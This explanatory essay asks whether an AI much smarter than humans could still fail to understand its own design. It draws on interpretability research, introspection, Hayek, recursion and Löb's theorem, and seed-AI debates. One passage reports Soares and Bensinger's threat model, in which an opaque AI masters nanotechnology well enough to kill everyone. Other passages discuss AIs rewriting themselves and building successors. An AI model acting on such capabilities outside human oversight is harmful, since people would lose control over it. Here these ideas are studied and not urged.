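# Can an AI be much smarter than humans without understanding its own design?

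## What the question asks

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, gets its abilities from training rather than from step-by-step instructions written by a person. Its builders can print every number inside it and still not be able to explain why those numbers let it translate a poem or find a bug. If such systems become much smarter than humans, they might understand how they work, or they might understand it as little as their builders do.

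A mathematician can prove a theorem without knowing what any of her neurons did, and studying neuroanatomy wouldn't improve the proof. Philosophers also generally hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010), that nobody can observe through introspection the early stages of vision or the process that picks out the sounds of speech. Human-level ability therefore need not include an understanding of one's own machinery, and it isn't clear why a smarter machine would be different.

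One reason is that an AI system could in principle copy itself, pause the copy, change a single connection and run the same thought again, which a person cannot do with her brain. It could also read the research literature on networks of its own kind. The old idea of a seed AI, which would be built to understand and rewrite its own program, depends on the machine using these advantages well.

"Much smarter" here means far better than the best human experts at most kinds of intellectual work, including scientific research. Such ability can be uneven. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific assessment, describes models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects. Explaining neural networks is one kind of intellectual work, so a system might be far ahead of people on most things and lag on that one.

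### How a network gets its weights

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the output to other neurons. People write the architecture, which fixes how many neurons there are, how they connect and which simple function they use. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that an architecture alone defines a family of networks with the same layout but different weights. Training searches that family for a network that can perform the task.

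The search needs a score. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers on a set of training examples. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the right answer during the first and longest stage of training is simply the next fragment of a real document. The training code then applies gradient descent: it works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

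w_new = w_old − η × (∂L/∂w),

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight shows the procedure. Let the output be w times x, and let the only training example be that an input of 2 should give 6. Start with w = 1. The output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. The next step brings the weight to 2.28, and further steps take it towards 3, a value nobody typed in. Anyone can read off what this network has learned, since a weight of 3 means "triple the input", but that method doesn't work with billions of weights, each of which matters only in combination with the others.

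Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. The largest networks now have trillions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

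Even the first half of that formula may be slightly overstated. Stein and Raidl argue that researchers with full access to a training run often don't understand how the network learned, a condition they call learning opacity. The update rule is simple, but the course of training is hard to follow because small differences in the starting weights can grow large, each update depends on the weights left by the previous one, and the training data steer the whole process. Researchers were surprised, for example, by benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data and still predicts new cases well. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because these sensitivities are part of how networks learn. Their argument shows that researchers can have full access to a training run without understanding it. It seems weaker as an argument for a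 limit on what they could come to understand, since the weather is also sensitive to its starting conditions and meteorologists still understand a good deal about storms.

### Four things "design" can mean

The phrase "its own design" could refer to the architecture and training code, the weights, the activations (the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes one input), or an explanation of why those weights produce the system's abilities. A system may have access to one of these but not another, and much of the disagreement about AI self-knowledge comes from people switching between these meanings.

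Textbooks cover the architecture and training code of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, explains the standard architecture and training pipeline and includes a case study in which students build a small chatbot from scratch. A language model trained on books like this can describe how such models work in general and can often write the code. It may still not know the details of its own design if its developer never published them. What it does know comes from texts, much as a medical student learns about the liver, and not from being a language model itself.

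A neural network uses its weights in every calculation, but they are not part of its input, so running doesn't reveal them to the network, just as thinking doesn't reveal a person's synapses to her. If someone gave the model the file containing its weights, it would have a complete description of itself, as its builders already do. It would then face the same difficulty they do in understanding how those weights produce its behavior.

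Activations are different because parts of the network do read them. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues express the stream at any layer as the representation of the input plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own contribution. A late layer, including one that helps produce words about the model itself, can therefore depend on what an early layer computed. This makes it mechanically possible for a model to report on its activations, but it doesn't show that any model does so accurately, since a layer can use a quantity without the network being able to describe it.

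The builders lack an explanation of how their system works. To have one, by Lillicrap and Kording's demanding test, people would need a language of description good enough to let them write a capable image recogniser directly, without training it. Nobody could do this in 2019, although researchers could inspect every weight and every operation. Lillicrap and Kording suspect the difficulty is that some skills are hard to compress into a short set of rules. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, despite its 255,168 possible games. No one has found a comparably short set for Go, and recognising everyday objects may be even harder to compress, because so much of the knowledge consists of facts that can't be worked out from a general principle. For example, an adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them.

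If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a full explanation of a capable network can't be short, but a partial one might still be useful. A librarian can understand how readers use a catalogue to find books without memorising the books, and an explanation of how a network stores and retrieves facts could likewise omit most of the facts. How much detail counts as "understanding one's design" is partly a matter of choice, and a stricter standard is harder for both machines and people to meet.

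Research on explanations of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue. Measuring the activations along that direction should reveal whether the concept is present, and Barez and colleagues also require that pushing the activations along it should change the network's behaviour accordingly. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out a recognisable step of computation. In superposition, a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because a space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

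Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so that inspecting them one at a time reveals little. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with mixed responses can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

### Introspection and outside study

A person who wants to know about her own mind can read a psychology text, look at her face in a mirror, or examine a readout of her brain activity, but she could learn about anyone else in the same ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these methods with introspection, which people can use to learn only about their own current or very recent mental states. Similarly, an AI system that loads a copy of its weights and runs experiments on it is studying itself from the outside. It introspects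 only if its report depends on the internal states it describes in a way that doesn't rely on evidence available to any observer.

Philosophers call the supposed advantage of introspection privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your expression, what you tell them or physiological measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides the idea into two claims, that such knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes gain it by a method only they can use. Most philosophers accept both claims, though a minority reject them. The second could be true without the first, since a method only you can use could still be unreliable.

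The definition needs more care for machines, because a system can be right about itself without any special access to itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man then reports that he has a fever. His report is accurate and was caused by the fever, by way of the thermometer, so some looser definitions would count it as introspection, even though anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

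Under Aoki and colleagues' strict definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity in a form the model can access, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it. This definition and Song and colleagues' can give different results. If an engineer can read an internal state from the activations with a tool that needs few resources, the state could still be privileged for Aoki and colleagues, whose observer sees only text, but perhaps not for Song and colleagues, whose third party may use the tool. Oddly, because Song and colleagues' definition depends on the resources a third party needs, a model could stop counting as introspective when someone invents a better probe, even though nothing inside the model has changed. Song and colleagues concede that their definition doesn't fit every intuition about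 extreme cases and say they want to capture the features that matter in practice. A fair test of whether an AI understands itself compares it with an outsider who has the same information, since doing better than an outsider who knows less is little evidence of self-understanding.

Introspection and outside study also reach different parts of the design. Philosophers use "introspection" to mean learning what is going on in one's own mind now or a moment ago. They generally don't think that people can directly introspect even their own character traits, which are standing dispositions rather than passing states. The nearest counterpart in a network is the difference between activations, which change with each input, and weights, which stay fixed. So a model with flawless introspection might report what it was computing without knowing why its weights make it compute that. Outside study could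 reach all four parts of the design, but a model would have no special advantage in studying itself this way, because an equally skilled model with the same file and tools should do just as well.

### What "cannot" might mean

The claim that an AI cannot understand its own design could mean that this is impossible in principle for any system, however long it works. It could also mean that a particular system can't do it with the tools, time and memory it has, or only that no system has done it yet. These claims need different evidence. Showing that it is impossible in principle requires something like a proof, whereas a failed experiment on one model shows, at most, what that model could do under those conditions. A lack of success so far is even weaker evidence, particularly in a young field.

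Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone can understand a trained neural network. They write that people may eventually do so, and note that seemingly impossible things have often turned out to be possible. It may also be impossible for anyone, in which case they think researchers should start looking for a way to prove it. Or a superhuman AI may understand such a network even though humans never do. This last possibility is easy to miss if we take "incomprehensible" to mean "incomprehensible to humans".

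Current researchers differ more in tone than in substance about how far AI systems can be understood. In a survey of work on explaining what a finished network does, Barez and colleagues describe the shortcomings of mechanistic interpretability, including incomplete explanations and methods that scale badly to large models, as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Stein and Raidl suspect that some opacity will never go away, but they are writing about how training produced the network. A system could understand its present workings quite well without having an explanation of how training produced them, much as a person can understand the rules of her native language without remembering how she learned it.

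A yes to the title question requires less than any of these claims. It is enough that an AI can become much smarter than humans before it understands its own design, even if that understanding is possible and not especially hard to reach. Only a system that outdid people at every intellectual task would have to outdo them at explaining neural networks. Even then, people can explain so little of a large network that the system could explain more than they can and still lack most of the explanation of its own abilities.

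## Formal limits on a system's knowledge of itself

The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that no brain can fully explain itself. His argument comes near the end of *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain sorts what reaches it through the senses.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

Hayek starts from the idea that explaining something means building a model of it in the brain. The brain recognises each element of a situation as belonging to a kind and knows how things of that kind behave. A brain that explains things is therefore a sorting device, and Hayek asks how complex such a device must be compared with the things it sorts.

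Hayek measures the complexity of an object by the number of headings under which a device classifies it, and the complexity of the device by the number of classes it can tell apart. By this measure, the device is always far more complex than the object. If there are ten headings and each either applies or doesn't, the object has a complexity of ten, but the device must respond differently to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Hayek's simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length, which needs a different response for each of many lengths, though any one object has only one. A device that builds models must be even more complex, because it must represent how each element would behave in other situations. Hayek concludes that nothing can explain an object as complex as itself, so the human brain can never fully explain its own operations. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it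 would have the same limit in explaining itself.

Hayek still thought the brain could be partly explained, because he thought explanation came in degrees. Someone who knows how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speed has what he calls an explanation of the principle, even if she can't predict, before building a particular clock, exactly how fast it will run. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, takes the phrase to mean a scientifically plausible general account that holds however the physiological details turn out. Hayek thought his own book gave such an account of the mind. He ruled out an explanation detailed enough to predict what a particular brain will do in particular circumstances. But he allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted it, just as a calculating machine solves problems that its designers never solved.

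Lewis's *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought* traces the argument back to a 1943 essay in which Hayek attacked the view that scientists should describe human action in purely physical terms. Hayek needed only a limit on detail. If nobody can fully translate beliefs and purposes into nerve impulses, social scientists have to go on talking about beliefs and purposes. Explaining why a network's weights let it translate a poem may need much less detail than that.

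A weakness of the argument is that Hayek counts only the properties an object actually has, but for the device he counts everything it could respond to. A copy of the length-sorting machine has one length, so the machine could sort it like any other object. Hayek could reply that a full explanation of the machine has to cover how it sorts. There are 2^1,024 ways, or about 10^308, of answering yes or no to each of 1,024 combinations, and he points out that a device able to tell all such schemes apart would have to be far more complex than any one of them.

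But a system can explain one scheme without telling it apart from every possible rival. "Say yes if at least five headings apply" is one of those 10^308 schemes, and it fits in a sentence. Hayek's own chapter on models gives a similar example, in which any of ten events in group A, combined with any of ten in group B and any of ten in group C, leads to the same result. A learner who treats the members of each group as alike needs one rule instead of a thousand. So the counting argument limits a system that has to be ready to explain anything as complex as itself, but it doesn't show that a system can't explain itself.

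Hayek's point is similar to a popular saying that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. In *Modern Adage*, O'Toole (2016) says the earliest source he found was a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. O'Toole also found attributions to the biologist Lyall Watson from 1980, which he had not yet verified. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits an IBM engineer, Emerson W. Pugh, who was born in 1929 and would have been about nine in 1938.

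A computer with twice as many memory chips can work through larger problems, but it is no harder to explain, because the new chips are copies of the old ones. So machines in general don't follow the rule that the saying assumes for brains, in which complexity and the power to understand rise together and neither can overtake the other.

### A program that contains its own description

A cruder argument is that nothing can contain a full description of itself, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *The Recursion Theorem*, a page of course notes, gives a version about machines. A machine must apparently be more complicated than whatever it makes, and nothing is more complicated than itself, so it seems that no machine could make a copy of itself. Programs that print their own text show that this is wrong. Here is one in the language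 Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name s. In the template, %r marks a gap for text in quotation marks, \n stands for a line break, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The output therefore begins with "s = " and the template in quotation marks, which reproduces line one. The rest of the output is the line break and "print(s % s)", which is line two. The program avoids the endless regress because the template has a gap where its own text would go.

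In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem. For any computable task f that takes the text of a program and an input x, there is a program e such that running e on x gives f(e, x). In other words, if a program can do something with another program's text, some program can do the same with its own. For example, a program can count its own characters, search itself for a particular error, or run a copy of itself one step at a time. In *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*, Moschovakis calls the proof trivial but says the theorem has many deep applications. His first example is self-reproducing machines.

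A neural network that has the file of its weights doesn't need the trick, though reading trillions of numbers takes a lot of computation. But having a description of itself isn't enough for understanding, because the two-line program doesn't understand any of the text it prints.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an exact explanation of a network's decision is just a copy of the network, and that anything simpler is inaccurate. He imagines a mortgage system that bases its decision on a hundred facts about an applicant but names only the top one or two as its reasons. He thinks a system analysing itself would have the same problem, and supports this with a result from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N zeros and ones but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information.

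That result shows that some strings can't be shortened, but not that a trained network is one of them. There is some reason to doubt that it is, since training fits the weights to patterns in data. Yampolskiy also requires an explanation to be 100 per cent accurate, a standard that hardly any explanation in science meets. For example, a doctor who explains a fever by an infection leaves out most of what the patient's cells are doing.

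### Predicting one's own next answer

Other limits on self-knowledge do hold. Suppose an engineer claims to have a predictor that can always tell what any program will answer to a yes-or-no question. A sceptic writes a program with three instructions:

1. Ask the predictor what this program will answer.
2. If the prediction is yes, answer no.
3. If the prediction is no, answer yes.

The recursion theorem allows the program to refer to its own text, so the first instruction is legitimate. The program gives the opposite of the predictor's yes or no, so the prediction is wrong. If the predictor never replies, it has also failed, so no such predictor can exist. The sceptic could also build the predictor into the program, which would then predict its own next answer and give the opposite. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program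 can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

The limit rules out only a forecast that is always right and also reaches the program in time for the program to contradict it. A bystander who sees the predictor reply yes still knows that the program will answer no. Anyone who reads the program's three instructions can explain why no prediction given to it will come true, so a system can be unable to predict itself even when its design is clear.

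A system can't predict its own behaviour by simulating itself exactly on its own hardware, because the simulation can't finish before the behaviour occurs. Suppose a computation takes a million steps, some of which simulate the whole computation. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the simulation would fill all million steps and leave none for using the result. A faster computer could finish the simulation sooner, but then a different machine would be making the prediction.

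Sometimes a shortcut gives a program's result without running every step. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives 500,500 with one multiplication and one division. Someone who understands how the sum works can use the formula to predict the result without doing the additions. No single method finds such a shortcut for every program, and some programs may not have one.

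### What no general method can decide

Henry Gordon Rice proved a broader limit in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than of how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "yes". Even a superhuman AI couldn't have a method that answers every question about the behaviour of every program.

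An AI studying its own design is analysing one program, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether a particular program is easy or hopeless to analyse. Anyone reading a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it will never print "yes", and programmers have proved useful facts about much longer programs. The theorem also allows for a tool that gives correct answers for many programs and "don't know" for the rest.

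The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A network that takes inputs of limited length and performs a fixed number of operations always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could answer any question about its outputs by trying every input.

In practice nobody could. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs exactly 1,000 tokens long is

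100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 inputs.

To know what such a network does on every input, people or machines have to reason about its structure. This can be easy. Nobody needs to test the one-weight network on every number to know that it triples its input. We can't judge from the size of the input space how hard this reasoning is for a large network.

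### Trusting one's own proofs

A system that rewrites itself has a reason to check that the new version will reason correctly. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this harder. It applies to formal systems, sets of axioms and rules of proof, that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "this system can prove P". Löb's theorem is then:

If the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

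So the system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

The proof relies on self-reference, like the program that prints its own text. There is a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume that the system proves □P → P, and suppose for the moment that S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. By the assumption, P is therefore true. This reasoning establishes "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. The system has now proved S, so it can prove that S is provable, and P follows.

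Suppose a system proved its own soundness, meaning that everything it proves is true. It would then have proved that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own soundness. The same reasoning yields Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that such a system can't prove its own consistency. According to the Man Without Qualities blog post *but our brain can't understand the picture*, Hayek saw his limit as a generalised case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But his argument in *The Sensory Order* depends on counting classes and doesn't use the notion of proof.

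*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goals, and that is deciding whether to build a successor of the same type. The agent can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs to trust the successor's proofs in general. If the successor uses the same formal system, the agent would have to prove that its own system is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. It could give the successor a weaker system that it can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the last. The paper shows that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but describes the underlying puzzles as only partly solved.

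Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program designed to improve itself through proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its own code, hardware and goal. It searches for a proof that rewriting part of its code now would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and it makes the change if it finds one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, groups Gödel machines with methods that search through possible source code for a provable improvement. He considers these methods optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. As an alternative, he describes a system with enough scientific skill to design and test its own replacement. Like a human engineer, such a system could test its designs without first proving that its own reasoning is sound.

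Being unable to prove that one's reasoning is sound is different from not understanding one's design. A Gödel machine, for example, has its complete code from the start. A programmer might know what every line of a short proof-checking program does and still be unable to prove its axioms sound using only those axioms. Conversely, someone can accept a correct proof that a chip multiplies properly without knowing how the chip does it.

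Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, which Yampolskiy cites in his paper on unexplainability, seems closer to the question of self-understanding. Charlesworth says it implies that no agent, human or artificial, can achieve self-comprehension under a "rigorous and deductive interpretation". Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. But people explain hearts and engines using experiments, without deducing everything from axioms, and an AI could study its own network in the same way.

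### Physical limits on self-measurement

Thomas Breuer extended the limits on self-knowledge to physical measurement in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), showing that an observer can't distinguish all the states of a system that contains the observer. For example, suppose a device has ten on-off switches and uses three of them to record the state of the whole device. The three switches can hold only 8 different records, but the device has 1,024 possible states, so on average 128 states share each record. An outside observer with enough memory could tell them all apart.

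David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) proves that for any device that observes, predicts or remembers, there is some question it can't answer correctly, whatever the laws of physics are. Like the diagonal argument, the proof uses a question whose right answer is the opposite of the one the device gives. Pierre-Simon Laplace had claimed that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could predict the entire future. Wolpert's result implies that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it was predicting, even if that universe were deterministic.

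### Abstraction and study in parts

The diagonal argument and Breuer's and Wolpert's results rule out complete self-prediction, but not a less detailed explanation of how the network works, because such an explanation doesn't have to predict every word the network will produce or record its exact state at every moment.

A system can also study itself in parts, without holding the whole explanation in memory at once. An auditor who can remember only a few numbers at a time can still check a thousand pages of accounts by working through them a page at a time and taking notes. Similarly, an AI could pause a copy of itself, study one layer, save its findings to a disk and go on to the next. If the AI kept learning in the meantime, the explanation would describe the paused copy instead of its current self, but it would probably still be useful if the two hadn't become too different.

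Hayek held that every mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody could fully explain one without explaining the rest. If every weight in a trained network similarly matters to every ability, studying the network piece by piece might reveal little.

But Hayek also saw that finite minds can predict the outside world only because events in it aren't all fully interdependent, which he called a "fortunate accident". This allows a brain to pick out nearly self-contained pieces and model those. An AI's ability to explain itself depends partly on whether its network has such pieces too, and researchers can find that out only by examining real networks.

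## Does greater intelligence bring self-understanding?

In the 2000s, the people who expected machines to improve themselves thought programmers would build in self-contained pieces, rather than search a network for them. Yudkowsky (2007), at the non-profit Singularity Institute, worked out how such a machine, called a seed AI, might develop.

### The seed AI

Yudkowsky described four stages in an AI's understanding of its own code. At first it could make the code run faster without changing the method, as many compilers do. Next it would understand what a piece of code was for, and so recognise what two different ways of storing the same list have in common. Later it could link particular algorithms to simple measures of how well it was thinking, and invent new algorithms to try. In the last stage it would have a general account of intelligence and could trace that account through its own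 thought processes down to the source code.

Yudkowsky didn't think self-understanding would come automatically. He expected a weak AI to understand only small parts of itself, for the same reason it would struggle with any complex system. But he did expect machines to have advantages over people. An AI could have a built-in sense for code, which human programmers lack. He compared these programmers to a painter without a visual cortex.

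Yudkowsky's main argument was that if people could program an AI to roughly human level, the AI should be able to take over the programming, because people had already shown that human-level ability was enough. This seems right for a program that people wrote and understood. With a trained network, though, people have only shown that they can write the training code. A human-level AI could presumably do that too, and train a successor, without anyone having explained the weights of either system. So the argument still gives a reason to expect AIs to build other AIs, but not to expect them to understand their own design.

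*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 exchange about whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such a method itself. If it succeeds, it can install the result and do better at the next task of the same kind. Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow, and that the question was which comparison mattered most. Yudkowsky took Hanson's main doubt to be whether the growth would happen in one place. The debate was therefore less about self-understanding than one might expect.

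When a reader objected that minds are too interconnected to upgrade part by part, Yudkowsky granted that a badly written AI might lack the insight to make changes better than random ones, and would then probably fail to improve itself. Similarly, according to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Recursive self improvement*, neural networks are likely to have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for it. So the seed AI view was never that intelligence alone lets every kind of mind understand itself.

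### Why code looks easy to edit

Alexander Kruel, a critic of these ideas, asked in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) how anyone knows that a given level of intelligence can handle its own complexity. He pointed out that many people can't even handle the complexity of a worm's brain. He also compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but the next important discovery may be further away too, so self-improvement would speed up only if the light's reach grew faster than the distance between discoveries.

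Kruel had no measurements of either, and his point was that the other side had none. The worm is a poor example as it stands, because most people have never tried to explain one, and what matters is how far the best scientists can get with good tools. But it does count against Hayek's idea that a more complex brain could explain ours, at least if the extra complexity is supposed to be enough. A human brain is far more complex than a worm's, and that alone hasn't enabled anyone to explain the worm.

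Max Daniel raised a related worry that an advanced AI's code might not be much easier to edit than a brain. Physically, rearranging matter on a disk isn't obviously easier than rearranging it in a skull. Programming is manageable because layers of description, from machine instructions up to readable languages, connect the hardware to the way people think. Daniel suspects that people could invent those layers only because the programs were so simple compared with human minds. An AI as capable as a person might be too complicated to describe this way, and a more capable one might be as complex relative to its own abilities as people are relative to theirs.

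Someone replied that people know how an AI was trained and for what objective, and can copy it and test many changes in parallel. Daniel answered that scientists also know a good deal about genes and education, but this doesn't tell them how to make one specific change to an adult's brain. His answer seems fair about training, but being able to experiment on copies is still a real advantage.

### Are brains opaque because they are complex?

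Another response to Kruel and Daniel is that brains are hard to understand for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent they are. Evolution built them by accumulating whatever worked, there is no documentation of their design, and living tissue is hard to probe. Neuroscientists find chimpanzee and rabbit brains baffling in many of the same ways as human brains. If the difficulty came from a mind trying to understand something as complex as itself, rabbit brains should be easy for humans to understand.

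A mind could be built in labelled modules, with comments in the code and, in places, proofs that the code is correct. To remember more facts, it could raise one number in a settings file, start a copy of itself with the new value and check whether the copy still worked.

Researchers can inspect the whole of a trained network, but this only partly helps the network understand its own design. Gradient descent, like evolution, keeps changes that improve performance without recording what they are for. Even an AI with a well-documented design might contain a few trained networks, each with a label describing its task and the conditions under which it had worked reliably, but not how it works. A current language model is more like one of those networks, with very little documented design around it.

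Yudkowsky's later work accepts much of this. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote Deep Blue by hand and can say what each part of its code does. (Deep Blue understood nothing about its design, so a clear design doesn't bring self-understanding either.) The supplement says a language model may have no description that is both short and complete, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places.

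The supplement still argues that intelligence has general principles that people could discover. Much the same genes built the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that invented nuclear reactors, with no separate organ for building reactors, so both abilities must share some common pattern. Knowing the general principles would give people what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, much as chemists understand fire but can't say which fragment of a log will be the first ember to float away. If such principles exist, an AI might learn them and use them to design a cleaner successor, while its own tangled weights stay mostly unexplained.

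### Hard technology first

Soares and Bensinger write in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that if the first general AI has a sufficiently complex and kludgy mind, it might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it could understand its own design. They say the main lesson of the preceding decade was that people might fumble their way to an AI that can do extraordinary things before it has improved itself much. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games by playing against itself, had already gone far beyond human play while being nowhere near general intelligence.

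They claim only that this could happen. The claim assumes that an AI's skill at nanotechnology can far exceed its skill at explaining neural networks. That is plausible, since people are much better at chemistry than at explaining networks, but nobody has tested it at that level. Soares also thinks it entirely plausible that the first general reasoners could study their own architecture and improve greatly as a result, so self-improvement could still matter early.

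In the post, Soares also says that Yudkowsky and his colleagues talked so much about recursive self-improvement around 2008 because it was a simple argument that AI could far exceed humans, which many people then denied. He grants that a seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before deep learning took off, but doesn't think this explains the emphasis. One commenter disagrees, saying that the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) actually meant to build a seed AI. The commenter cites the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

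Yudkowsky's paper supports the commenter. Near the end, he says he intends to try to build a mind as soon as his organisation finds the funding. If the institute planned to design in self-understanding, then the expectation of it came largely from that plan, and much of the reason for expecting it disappeared when developers turned to training large networks instead.

### Competence, comprehension and closure

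The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that don't depend on understanding. A pocket calculator adds correctly without understanding numbers, and natural selection produced wings without understanding aerodynamics. Dennett thought that human understanding is itself built from many small competences of this kind. If he was right, it wouldn't be odd for a superhuman system to be made of parts that understand nothing, and there is no obvious reason to expect the system as a whole to understand how those parts work.

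The main objection is that calculators and wings are too narrow as examples to settle anything about a general intelligence. A system that does original research in immunology, notices its own errors and explains its findings seems to comprehend immunology, and it might be able to comprehend itself in the same way. Dennett could accept most of this, because he held that comprehension comes in degrees. But a system could understand immune cells for a long time without understanding the weights that make it good at immunology.

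The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be cognitively closed to something, meaning that it can't form the concepts needed to understand it, however long it tries. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Since closure depends on the kind of mind, an AI could in principle be superb at physics and still be closed to its own design.

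Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone its answer, whereas people understand the questions McGinn says they can never answer. It's hard to find a clear case of a question that people fully understand but can never answer, though such cases would be hard to recognise. McGinn's argument also concerns consciousness, which he thought neither introspection nor brain science could link to the brain. By contrast, anyone can measure both a network's weights and its outputs.

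Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives reasons for and against a fixed ceiling on what a mind can learn. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and humans might have a ceiling too. Against a ceiling, people can't visualise a four-dimensional object, but they have found ways to represent one and work out its properties, and they get better at this with practice. The argument Hall finds most compelling is that the scientific community keeps learning things no individual could learn alone, and that anyone able to build a human-level AI could build one that works like such a community. This suggests that a group can get past the limits of its members, but not how long that would take for a network with trillions of weights.

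Hall also separates speed from ability. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times faster on hardware of the same price and could produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Such a system might come to understand itself through the amount of work it could do, if human-quality work can solve the problem at all.

### A toy model

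These positions differ partly over two rates of growth, and a toy model makes this easier to see. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that real systems follow it. Let C be a system's general capability, with C = 1 for some starting system. Suppose that the most complex design it can explain has complexity A = C^a, and that its own design has complexity D = C^b. Then

A / D = C^a / C^b = C^(a − b).

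A ratio of 1 or more means the system can explain its own design. As capability grows, the ratio rises only if a is greater than b.

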